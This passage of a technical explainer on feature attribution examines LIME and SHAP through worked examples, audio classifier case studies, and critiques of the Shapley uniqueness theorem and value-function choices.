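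L is the weighted squared error, which measures how badly g imitates the classifier near x. D is the distance between the sample and the original, and the kernel width σ sets how fast a sample's weight π falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for models with at most K non-zero weights and to infinity for all others, so an explanation never lists more than K parts. The simple model is g(z′) = b + w·z′. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* that the original paper left out the constant b and defined D as a distance between the inputs themselves, while the published code includes b and computes D from the ones and zeros.

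The kernel width can change LIME's explanation substantially even when the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector gives an excerpt a 0.9 probability of containing singing if at least one of two segments is audible, and 0.1 if both are hidden. If all four versions of the excerpt count equally, LIME gives each segment a weight of 0.4. If the original counts 1, the versions with one hidden segment 0.5 each and the version with both hidden 0.1, each segment's weight drops to 0.16. The linear model also fits poorly, since with equal weighting it predicts a probability of 1.1 for the original excerpt.

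Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that LIME's weights are proportional to the classifier's gradient if the classifier is linear, but also that a poor choice of parameters can make LIME miss important features. Mardaoui (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found that its explanations of linear models and decision trees are meaningful for text too. Neither result covers a large neural network, and according to *Regional Explanations* (2026) the kernel width is hard to choose when there are many features. (Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear model with a different weighting of the samples.)

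### LIME as a check on accuracy

The newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" shows that held-out accuracy can be misleading. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism, its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of the words that don't generalise, did worse on newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the first version, but most people without machine learning expertise who saw explanations from both picked the second.

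Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a probe on Inception, a frozen network for labelling photographs. The probe is a logistic regression that uses activations from an early layer to separate wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

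Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the snow themselves, and it was easy to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three types of explanation, including feature attribution, on cues that the user didn't know about. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, and attributions sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not rely on. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

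### The singing detectors

Mishra and colleagues studied classifiers that decide whether a short piece of music contains singing. Two of them, a decision tree and a random forest (a collection of trees that vote), received 120 numbers summarising the sound spectrum of a one-second excerpt. A decision tree's rule, such as "the third coefficient is below Y", is readable but doesn't correspond to anything a listener would recognise. So Mishra and colleagues applied LIME to the sound itself. They cut each excerpt into ten 100-millisecond segments, drew 1,000 samples with random segments set to zero, and kept the three most influential segments.

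The tree was 71.4% accurate and the forest 76.3%. Always answering "singing" would have scored 57.5%, the share of the test set that was singing, so both classifiers had apparently learned something about singing. The table gives the explanations for four excerpts that both classifiers labelled correctly, with segments numbered from 0 to 9.

| Excerpt | Segments with singing | Tree's probability of singing | Tree's top segments | Forest's probability of singing | Forest's top segments |
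|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0–9 | 0.97 | 6, 7, 9 | 0.85 | 2, 0, 7 |
| 178 | 0–9 | 0.86 | 9, 8, 4 | 0.86 | 9, 6, 0 |
| 58 | 0–3 | 0.80 | 6, 5, 3 | 0.76 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 124 | 6–9 | 0.92 | 0, 4, 6 | 0.84 | 6, 9, 8 |

Excerpts 41 and 178 contain singing throughout, so every segment that could appear in an explanation has a voice in it. But when Mishra and colleagues listened to the tree's top segments, they heard a strong instrumental onset (the start of a note) in most of them and suspected that the tree was detecting onsets. To test this, they used excerpts 58 and 124, which are instrumental except for 400 milliseconds of singing.

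In excerpt 58, the tree's top segments were 6, 5 and 3, and only segment 3 contains singing. In excerpt 124, they were 0, 4 and 6, and only segment 6 contains singing. So four of the tree's six top segments had no singing, even though it predicted singing with 80% and 92% confidence. Five of the forest's six top segments contained singing.

This is weaker evidence against the tree than it looks. Four of the ten segments in each excerpt contain singing, so picking three at random from each would yield two or fewer sung segments in total more than half the time. The forest's five out of six would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The explanations therefore provide no evidence that the tree responded to the voice, but noisy explanations of a classifier that did respond to it could look the same. Mishra and colleagues also ranked the segments by the size of their weights without listing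 the signs, so a highly ranked instrumental segment might have counted against singing.

Mishra et al. state in the abstract that the tree "fails to generalise", and repeat the claim in the introduction. But unlike Ribeiro and colleagues, who tested on a second dataset of web pages, they did not test the tree on a second dataset. In discussing the excerpts, they say more cautiously that the explanations raise questions about generalisation. The case supports the narrower conclusion that an accuracy 14 points above the majority rate did not show that the tree responded to singing, because an instrumental cue that tends to accompany singing could have produced the same score.

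All four excerpts come from one song. The tree's inputs were standard measurements of sound, not activations, so it was not a probe, and no language model was involved. Time segments also can't separate a voice from instruments playing at the same time. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) describes AudioLIME, a later variant that separates a recording into tracks such as vocals and drums and then hides whole tracks. This would test the onset hypothesis more directly.

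### The neural network

The third detector in the 2017 paper was a convolutional neural network that takes 1.6 seconds of sound as a spectrogram, a grid showing loudness at each time and frequency. Mishra and colleagues cut the grid into 24 blocks. In an excerpt with singing only in the first 900 milliseconds, the three blocks with the largest positive weights all contained singing, and the blocks with negative weights all came after the first second.

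They then compared LIME with saliency maps, which use the network's gradient to score how strongly each point of the spectrogram affects the output. Across 1,349 excerpts, LIME's three blocks contained on average 46.5% of the points that the saliency map highlighted. If those points were spread evenly, three of the 24 blocks would contain only about 12.5% of them, though even perfect agreement would not show that either method was right. Agreement ranged from under 10% to 100%, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that a linear model may fit badly where the network's decision boundary is highly curved.

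### Repeated runs and replacement content

LIME draws its samples at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. Mishra and colleagues chose 1,000 samples as a compromise between stability and computing time. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) retrained the neural network and explained 400 excerpts five times each, using ten time segments. The explanations became stable only at about 50,000 samples, and even then the top three segments from each of the five runs typically included four different segments in total. Rerunning LIME on excerpts 58 and 124 might therefore have given different segments. Ten segments have only 1,024 combinations of present and hidden. Running the classifier once on each combination, and weighting it by how often LIME would draw it, would remove the variation from random sampling with much less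 computation than 50,000 samples.

Instability is sometimes less serious. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, and the rankings of the top ten patches had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement.

The explanation also depends on what replaces a hidden segment, and taking more samples doesn't solve this problem. The 2017 study used zeros, but the network's input is a logarithmic spectrogram, where zero does not mean silence and may make a quiet passage louder. For one excerpt with singing, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues got an explanation made up of segments 1, 4 and 3 when they replaced hidden segments with zeros, and segments 5, 7 and 8 when they used the excerpt's average value.

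To find out which replacement works best, they inserted three sung segments into instrumental excerpts and kept the 656 mixtures in which the network detected singing. The last row gives the expected result of picking at random.

| Replacement content | All three sung segments named (%) | At least two named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | 34 | 83.7 |
| Zeros | 23.9 | 80.8 |
| Random noise | 18.4 | 80.0 |
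| Minimum of the excerpt | 7.2 | 62.7 |
| (Random picks) | 0.8 | 18.3 |

LIME does far better than chance here, though it rarely gets the full answer. Some of the errors may come from the network, which was not trained on such mixtures. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues recommend choosing the content that best recovers the known singing. That is reasonable for a detector already known to respond to voice, but it is circular if the aim is to find out whether the detector does, which was the aim with the decision tree.

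### Tests with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a different label. Praher and colleagues made such examples for a newer singing detector. Because the change causes the wrong label, they could check whether LIME finds it. They divided each spectrogram into 20 blocks and ran LIME with 8,192 samples. They then took the parts of the change that fell in LIME's top three blocks and added only those to the original recording.

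This flipped the label in only 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the type of attack and the direction of the flip. Choosing the blocks where the change was largest worked better in almost every comparison. When changing a single block was enough to flip the label, LIME identified that block less than half the time, compared with 5% for guessing. LIME's fidelity score, which measures how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs, was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, so a user could not have used it to tell them apart. LIME succeeded when the researchers drew conspicuous shapes on the spectrogram.

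LIME may have failed partly because its method doesn't match the test. LIME replaces a whole block, including the music in it, while Praher and colleagues add only a small adversarial change. Removing a block of loud singing may therefore affect the output more than removing the block that contains the change. Even so, someone who used LIME to find out why the label had flipped would often have received the wrong answer.

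### Confirming an explanation

Unlike the 2017 study, Chettri, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-Based Replay Spoofing Detection System*, changed what the explanations pointed to and measured the effect over a whole dataset. Their network distinguishes genuine speech from replayed recordings, which attackers use to fool voice-based security. They cut four-second inputs into ten segments and explained every recording that the network classified correctly with more than 70% confidence. For all 1,504 such replayed recordings in the training set, the most influential segment was the first (1,208 times) or the last (296 times). Of 50 replayed recordings they inspected, 36 had tones like those of a telephone keypad in the first segment. The tones look like a peculiarity of the dataset rather than an effect of replaying.

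They then replaced the first and last segments of correctly detected replays with the opening of a genuine recording. The equal error rate, the error rate at the cutoff where both kinds of mistake are equally frequent, rose from 7.6% to 34.1% on the development set and from 10.6% to almost 30% on the evaluation set. In a further test, they trimmed the start of replays that the network had missed, so that speech began sooner, and the rates fell to 5.9% and 7.8%. This is much stronger evidence than four excerpts from one song. A control that replaced two middle segments would make it stronger still, since pasting genuine speech anywhere might make a replay seem more genuine.

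Bolaños and colleagues came closer to testing LIME on a probe. They trained a small network to recognise emotions from the activations of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model. Adding coughs to the happy recordings only raised the AUROC for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943. A variant of LIME that replaces the linear model with a random forest then located the coughs with an average AUROC of 0.92. The forest also beat linear models every time on their other datasets. The best replacement content again varied, with noise working better for drum sounds and zeros for speech, music and dog sounds.

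In the recording that Bolaños and colleagues show in detail, some of the attribution for the classifier trained without coughs also fell on the cough, though more fell on the word "great". They think the cough did affect this classifier's output somewhat, because its training data probably contained few coughs. An attribution to a cough in one recording is therefore not enough to show that a classifier learned to treat coughing as a sign of happiness. Removing the coughs from all the test recordings and measuring the AUROC again would show how much each classifier depends on them.

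## SHAP values

LIME's attributions depend on a kernel width that someone has to choose, and its linear model may not match the classifier's output even on the input it explains. Lundberg and Lee instead listed the properties that attributions should have and looked for attributions that have them all. They found them using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. According to *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied the rule to individual predictions in 2010. SHAP values come from applying this rule with a model's features as the group's members and the model's prediction as the earnings.

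### Additive explanations

Take one input x with M features. As in LIME, a vector z′ marks each feature as known (1) or absent (0). Lundberg and Lee call these ones and zeros simplified inputs. An additive explanation is a model of the form

g(z′) = φ0 + Σ φi z′i

where φi is the attribution of feature i and φ0 is the starting value, with no feature known. One simplified input can stand for many numbers. In a language model, for instance, the whole vector for a token can count as a single feature.

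The table lists the six earlier methods that Lundberg and Lee identified as having this form.

| Method | What replaces an absent feature | How the method computes attributions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Nothing for a word, the average of neighbouring pixels for an image patch | Weighted linear regression |
| DeepLIFT | The value in a reference input that the user chooses | Passes the change in output back through the network, layer by layer |
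| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Zero | Equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation at zero |
| Shapley regression values | Nothing (the researcher retrains the model without the feature) | Shapley's formula |
| Shapley sampling values | Values from the training data | Shapley's formula on a random sample of cases |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Values from the training data | Nearly the same sampling |

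Any list with one score per feature and a constant fits the shared form, even if the numbers are random. Further requirements are needed to separate good attributions from bad ones.

### Three properties

The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the subset S count as known. It equals the prediction f(x) when all features are known and v(∅) when none are, where ∅ is the empty set. Lundberg and Lee ask for feature attributions to satisfy three properties.

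1. Local accuracy: the attributions and the starting value add up to the prediction. If x′ is the simplified version of x itself, then f(x) = φ0 + Σ φi x′i, with φ0 = v(∅).
2. Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets no credit. If x′i = 0, then φi = 0.
3. Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the others, its attribution must not fall. In symbols, if v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S without i, then φi for v′ is at least as large as φi for v.

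LIME can violate local accuracy. In the earlier example, where a singing detector scored an excerpt with two segments, LIME with equal weighting gave each segment 0.4 but predicted 1.1 for the excerpt, while the detector's actual output was 0.9. SHAP also gives each segment 0.4, but it starts from 0.1, the detector's output with both segments hidden, so the total is 0.9.

Missingness rarely matters in practice, because every feature of the original input is usually present and x′ is all ones. It is easily confused with a different rule, that a feature which never changes the output should get zero attribution. Shapley values also satisfy that rule.

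### The Shapley formula

Suppose the features become known one at a time, in some order, and each gets credit for the change in v when it arrives. These credits always add up to v(all features) − v(∅), but they depend on the order. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all M! orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of features that arrive before feature i gives

φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

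where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the features after i in (M − |S| − 1)! orders.

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two subsets with one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features. The weights for each size of S add up to 1/3 because a feature is equally likely to arrive first, second or third.

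### Two worked examples

Lundberg and Lee's first example is a sickness score. The score is 2 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 with neither. The task is to explain the score of a patient who has both.

- If the fever comes first, it changes the score from 0 to 5, a credit of 5, and the cough then changes it from 5 to 2, a credit of −3.
- If the cough comes first, the credits are reversed.

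Each symptom's average is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and 1 + 1 gives the score of 2.

The fever's SHAP value is 1, but curing the fever alone would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5, so a positive SHAP value doesn't mean that removing the symptom would lower the score. LIME's attributions can reflect this. With the unequal weights from the detector example (1 for the original input, 0.5 for each version with one part hidden and 0.1 for the version with both hidden), LIME would give each symptom −1.4. Both methods describe the same function correctly, but LIME gives more weight to small changes to this patient, while SHAP divides the full difference in score between a healthy person and this patient among the symptoms.

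In the second example, three men answer quiz questions, and the group earns $1 for each question its best member gets right. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so the group earns $5. An absent man counts as getting 0 right.

| Order of arrival | Credit to the first man | Credit to the second man | Credit to the third man |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First, third, second | 5 | 0 | 0 |
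| Second, first, third | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Second, third, first | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Third, first, second | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Third, second, first | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result. The first man adds 5 to the empty set, 1 to the second man alone, 5 to the third man alone and 1 to the two together, so his share is 5/3 + 1/6 + 5/6 + 1/3 = 3. The first and second men could each have earned the first four dollars alone, so they split them, and the first man keeps the fifth because only he could have earned it.

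### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee's main theorem is that, for a given way of turning x into simplified inputs, only the Shapley values have all three properties. They rely on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young. Young's proof also assumes symmetry, meaning that two features get the same attribution if they add the same amount to every subset of the others. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry among their assumptions in 2016 but dropped it in 2017, arguing that consistency already implies it.

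Consistency doesn't imply symmetry, and without symmetry the theorem is false. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) both give counterexamples that assign credit in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. In the quiz, the order first, second, third gives shares of 5, 0 and 0. Local accuracy holds because the shares add up to 5. Consistency holds because each share is what one man adds to a fixed subset, so it can't fall if none of his contributions falls. Missingness holds because no man is missing from the original group. The shares 5, 0, 0 and 3, 2, 0 therefore both satisfy the theorem's conditions.

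Van Batenburg proves a corrected version of the theorem that adds symmetry back and restricts the conditions to features present in the original input. He also shows that the formula printed in the theorem violates local accuracy, because it counts feature i as part of the subset but uses the weights for subsets without it. For the quiz, this would require the factorial of −1. The correct weights appear earlier in the paper that states the theorem, in the description of Shapley regression values.

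The missing assumption matters beyond the proof because symmetry is not always desirable. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) lists asymmetric Shapley values, a variant that relaxes symmetry to account for causal structure. If one feature causes another, someone might reasonably want the cause to come before the effect in every order.

### Sampling

The exact formula requires evaluating v on all 2^M subsets of the M features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and a short paragraph of 30 tokens has more than a billion if each token is a feature. SHAP values are therefore usually estimated.

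Shapley sampling draws random orderings of the features and averages each feature's credit over them. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* does this for a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The forest gives Henry, a 47-year-old man travelling in first class, a survival probability of 0.246. Over 25 random orderings, the credit for first class ranged from 0.121 to 0.232, with an average of 0.159. The credit for his fare ranged from −0.032 to 0.070, with an average of 0.002.

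More orders would make both averages more precise, but the range would remain. It reflects an interaction, since what the fare adds depends on which features the model already has. An attribution near zero can therefore mean that a feature hardly matters or that its effects cancel out. According to the source, Shapley values can mislead for models that are not additive, because they divide a payoff among the features, while the user may want to know how each feature affects it.

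### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP gets all the attributions from one weighted linear regression. It works like LIME but replaces the hand-picked kernel with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where s is the number of known features and C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For four features, a subset of one has a weight of 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, a subset of two has 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125, and a subset of three has 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 0.25. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the regression to fit those two cases exactly. In practice the software imposes φ0 = v(∅) and φ0 + Σ φi = f(x) as constraints.

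LIME gives the most weight to versions close to the original. The Shapley kernel gives high weight to both nearly empty and nearly full subsets, and much less to each half-full subset. With 15 features, a single-feature subset has 1,716 times the weight of a seven-feature subset. But there are 6,435 seven-feature subsets, so their combined weight is still a quarter that of the 15 single-feature subsets.

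For the quiz, M = 3 and each subset of one or two men has weight 1/3. The regression therefore finds the three shares that add up to 5 and minimize the total squared error on those six subsets.

| Subset | Actual earnings | Prediction from shares of 3, 2 and 0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Second man | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third man | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 5 | 5 | 0 |
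| First and third | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Second and third | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The squared errors sum to 16, and no other split of the $5 gives a smaller sum. Shares of 5, 0 and 0, for example, give 32. Even the best additive explanation fits this game poorly for smaller groups, since it predicts $3 for the first man alone when he would earn $5. Local accuracy only guarantees that the explanation matches the model at the input itself, not near it.

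Game theorists already knew that Shapley values solve a minimisation problem of this kind. Lundberg and Lee supported their version with a computation for up to 10 features and, for more features, tests on thousands of random models. In a review published with the paper, a NeurIPS 2017 reviewer called the original proof incomplete. Van Batenburg gives a full proof for any number of features.

Kernel SHAP is exact only if the regression includes every subset of features. With many features, it has to sample subsets, so its attributions can vary between runs, as LIME's do. The value function can also introduce error, even when the regression includes every subset. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the known values, but the usual software fills in absent features from background data as if they were independent of the known ones.

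### Linear SHAP

For a linear model f(x) = Σ wi xi + b with independent features, no sampling is necessary:

φi = wi (xi − E[xi])

E[xi] is the average of feature i in the background data. Each attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. A feature with a large weight gets nothing if its value is average, so attributions can't be read as weights. (The score w·h + b of a logistic probe is a linear function of this kind.)

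Lundberg and Lee print φ0 = b alongside this formula, which is generally wrong. Let f(x) = 2x1 + 3x2 + 1, with averages of 1 and 2, and explain the input (4, 1). The prediction is 12, and the attributions are 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 and 3 × (1 − 2) = −3, which sum to 3. Local accuracy then requires a starting value of 9, but b is only 1. The correct formula is

φ0 = b + Σ wi E[xi]

which is 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 here. This is the model's average output, as it should be when no feature is known. The printed version holds only if Σ wi E[xi] is zero, for example after the researcher has centred every feature on zero. The error doesn't affect the attributions, but anyone who checks that they add up to the prediction will find a gap.

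### Deep SHAP and later methods

Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT to make use of a neural network's structure. It calculates SHAP values for small components that have a quick exact solution, such as a single linear step or a maximum. It then converts these values into multipliers, which represent how much of a change in a component's output to attribute to a change in one of its inputs. Finally, it passes the multipliers back through the network to the original features. This takes far less computation than running the network on thousands of subsets.

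Deep SHAP attributions need not equal the SHAP values of the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product x1·x2·x3, where all three features are 1 and their reference values are 0. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. If a network first computes x1·x2 and then multiplies by x3, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to x3 and half to the product, which x1 and x2 split, so the attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes x2·x3 first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, which treats its three inputs identically, so the differences come only from the order of multiplication. The attributions still add up to the prediction, which makes this kind of error hard to notice.

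The component formulas can also be wrong. Lundberg and Lee's paper includes Max SHAP, a fast algorithm for computing SHAP values when a function returns the maximum of its inputs. A reviewer tested the submitted version on inputs of 10 and 6 with reference values of 9 and 0. The second input never affects the maximum, so its SHAP value should be 0, but the algorithm gave it 3. The reviewer wrote in revised comments that the problems had been corrected.

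Mosca and colleagues list several methods that were later added to the SHAP software. TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for decision trees and collections of trees. PartitionSHAP speeds up Kernel SHAP by grouping features into a hierarchy. This grouping suits text because neighbouring words interact.

### Sample efficiency

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one input to each tree, they repeated every estimate 200 times at a range of sample sizes. Kernel SHAP estimated the Shapley values more accurately than Shapley sampling did with the same number of model runs, and its results varied less between repeats.

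This is good evidence about how much computation estimation takes, at least for small trees. The tested version of Kernel SHAP also used a penalty that pushes small attributions towards zero, which should help when 97 of 100 features have no effect. A reviewer pointed out that the paper contained no advice on how many model runs a user needs, and two trees with one input each are too few to base such advice on.

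LIME's estimates converged to different values. In the 2016 version of the experiment, LIME even produced effects with the opposite sign from the Shapley values on the tree with 10 features. The sickness score shows that this can happen without any error in the estimates, because the two methods weight the same outputs differently. The disagreement therefore counts against LIME only for someone who already wants the Shapley properties.

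### The user studies

Lundberg and Lee also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to divide the credit in the two worked examples. There were 30 participants for the sickness score and 52 for the quiz. They report the most common answer in each group, but not how many participants gave it. They found that SHAP agreed with the human answers much more closely than the other methods did.

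The sickness score is a weak test of Shapley's formula because the two symptoms play identical roles, so any method that treats them equally and assigns a total of 2 must give 1 to each. The quiz is a stronger test because the three men differ, so equal treatment and a correct total don't determine how the top two should share the money. A split of 3 and 2 suggests that people consider what each man could have earned without the other.

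This kind of agreement can show that Shapley's rule matches how people share credit when they know exactly how the outcome was produced. That is useful because an explanation should mean what its reader takes it to mean. But it can't show that SHAP reveals how an unfamiliar model works. The participants could see the rule that produced each outcome, each example had at most three inputs, and it was clear what an absent symptom or an absent man meant. None of this is true of a neural network with hundreds of correlated inputs, and people don't independently know the right answer to compare with SHAP's.

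One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the two cases "have been chosen to favor SHAP" and described a unit that detects a pattern in an image and outputs zero when the match is too poor. A person might give no pixel credit for an output of zero, but SHAP may still give positive scores to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest.

SHAP values can differ from what most people would call credit for an outcome, as an invented example with two inputs shows. A unit computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). The input to explain is (1, 0), and absent features take their values from the reference (0, 1). The output is 0 for both. If x1 is changed from its reference value first, the input becomes (1, 1) and the output rises to 1, then falls back to 0 when x2 is changed. In the other order, the output stays at 0 throughout. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, giving x1 a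 score of 0.5 and x2 a score of −0.5. These scores correctly show that the two changes offset each other in one of the orders, which someone debugging the unit might want to know.

### The masking test

In their third experiment, Lundberg and Lee measured a network's response instead of people's opinions. They used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and images of the digit 8. For each method, they used the attributions to choose 20% of the pixels to remove so that the 8 would turn into a 3, then measured the change in log odds between the two digits. Over 20 random images, removing the pixels chosen with Kernel SHAP or a newer version of DeepLIFT, revised to better approximate Shapley values, changed the output more than removing those chosen with the original DeepLIFT.

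This test is closer to the interventions that researchers use to check probes, because it changes the input and records what the network does. An 8 with part of its left side erased looks like a 3, so the altered images are probably less artificial than most inputs with missing parts. But the evidence covers 20 images, one network and one pair of digits. The methods also didn't explain quite the same quantity, since SHAP explained the network's output, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised form of its last linear layer.

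The masking test did not include LIME. Lundberg and Lee explain that standard LIME divides an image into patches, which doesn't suit choosing single pixels. The reviewer replied that Kernel SHAP differs from LIME only in its weighting, so they could have used LIME's kernel in their own code. That comparison would have tested the Shapley kernel itself. The masking result supports SHAP over one older method but doesn't show whether SHAP does better than LIME.

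Masking also favours methods that define absence the same way the test does. If a method estimates the effect of setting pixels to a certain value, and the test sets them to that same value, a good score shows that the method predicts the effect of that particular change well. The methods could rank differently with another replacement, as happened with LIME on music.

### What the theorem leaves open

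With symmetry restored, the uniqueness theorem identifies one way of dividing v(all features) − v(∅) among the features, but it does not determine v itself. In the quiz, suppose an absent man is replaced by a typical contestant with 3 correct answers instead of 0. The group now starts from $3, and only the top two men can improve on that. If the first man arrives before the second, he adds $2 and the second adds nothing. If he arrives after the second, each adds $1. Averaging over arrival orders gives shares of $1.50, $0.50 and $0.

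With the starting value of 3, these shares add up to 5, and they have every property in the corrected theorem, as do the shares of 3, 2 and 0. The game and the three men's scores are the same in both versions, but changing the meaning of absence halves the first man's share and reduces the second man's by three quarters. The theorem provides no reason to prefer either version.

The choice of simplified inputs also affects SHAP values. In the product x1·x2·x3, with all values at 1 and all references at 0, each feature gets 1/3. If a researcher groups x1 and x2 into one feature, the group and x3 get 1/2 each, so x3 gets more credit although neither its value nor the function has changed. A language model's tokeniser can split a rare word into several tokens, so a neighbouring word's attribution may depend on whether the researcher treats tokens or whole words as features.

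Once a researcher has fixed the features and the value function, the corrected theorem rules out other divisions, including the fixed-order shares in the quiz and Deep SHAP's two answers for the product. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go too far when they argue that the many possible value functions vary so much in their results that the uniqueness result is meaningless. Lundberg and Lee themselves limit their theorem to a given mapping to simplified inputs. But the theorem can't support the common claim that SHAP gives the one correct explanation of a prediction, because two people who choose different features or value functions can compute exact SHAP values for the same model and input and get different numbers.

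In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the value function is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values, and argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement may be estimation error, but much of it could remain even if every method were exact, because the methods define a feature's contribution differently.

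The properties also constrain attributions only relative to v, which depends on the data as well as the model. Consistency, for example, compares what a feature adds to v, and a feature can add to v even if the model never uses it. This can happen when v averages over inputs that share the known values, because learning one feature then also reveals something about the features correlated with it. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a linear model of diabetes progression. Seven of its ten features had zero weight, yet SHAP values based on such averages gave them non-zero attributions.

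## What counts as an absent feature

Unused features received credit in the diabetes model because of the rule used to fill in values for absent features. Most models need a value for every input, so computing v(S) for a subset S requires values for the features outside S. Researchers mainly use two rules to choose these values.

### Conditional and interventional values

Let x be the input to explain, X a random input from the data, and R the features outside S. The rules are

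conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The conditional rule averages the model's output over values of the absent features that are likely given the known features. The interventional rule averages over background values of the absent features, regardless of the known ones. Suppose a model predicts running speed from height and weight, and we know only that someone is two metres tall. The conditional rule averages over the weights of people about that height. The interventional rule averages over everyone's weight, including that of a much shorter person who weighs 45 kg. The term "interventional" comes from causal inference, where an intervention sets a variable by hand and so breaks its usual link to other variables. Here, the intervention sets inputs of f, not a language model's activations.

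Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional rule, but Kernel SHAP uses the interventional one. The two rules agree if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee assume independence because conditional averages are hard to estimate. If the model is also linear, they replace each absent feature with its average.

Under the interventional rule, a researcher can take all absent features from the same background example or draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice can change even the starting value. If x1 and x2 are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often, the average of x1·x2 is 0.5 when they come from the same example and 0.25 when they are drawn separately.

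### A duplicated feature

Let f(x1, x2) = x1, and suppose x2 always equals x1 in the data. Both features average 0, and both are 1 in the input to explain.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x2 alone is known. The interventional rule draws x1 from the background data, where its average is 0, while the conditional rule sets x1 to 1, the value implied by x2. Under the interventional rule, x1 contributes 1 whether it is added first or second, so the attributions are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so the attributions are (½, ½).

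Other functions give the same output as f on every input in the data, because x1 and x2 never differ there.

| Function | Conditional attributions | Interventional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| x2 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| 101·x1 − 100·x2 | ½, ½ | 101, −100 |

Conditional values are the same for these functions because they depend only on inputs that occur in the data. Interventional values differ between the functions, but only because they also depend on inputs where x1 and x2 are unequal, which never occur. Most of the dispute over SHAP is about which of these two problems is worse.

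### Arguments for each rule

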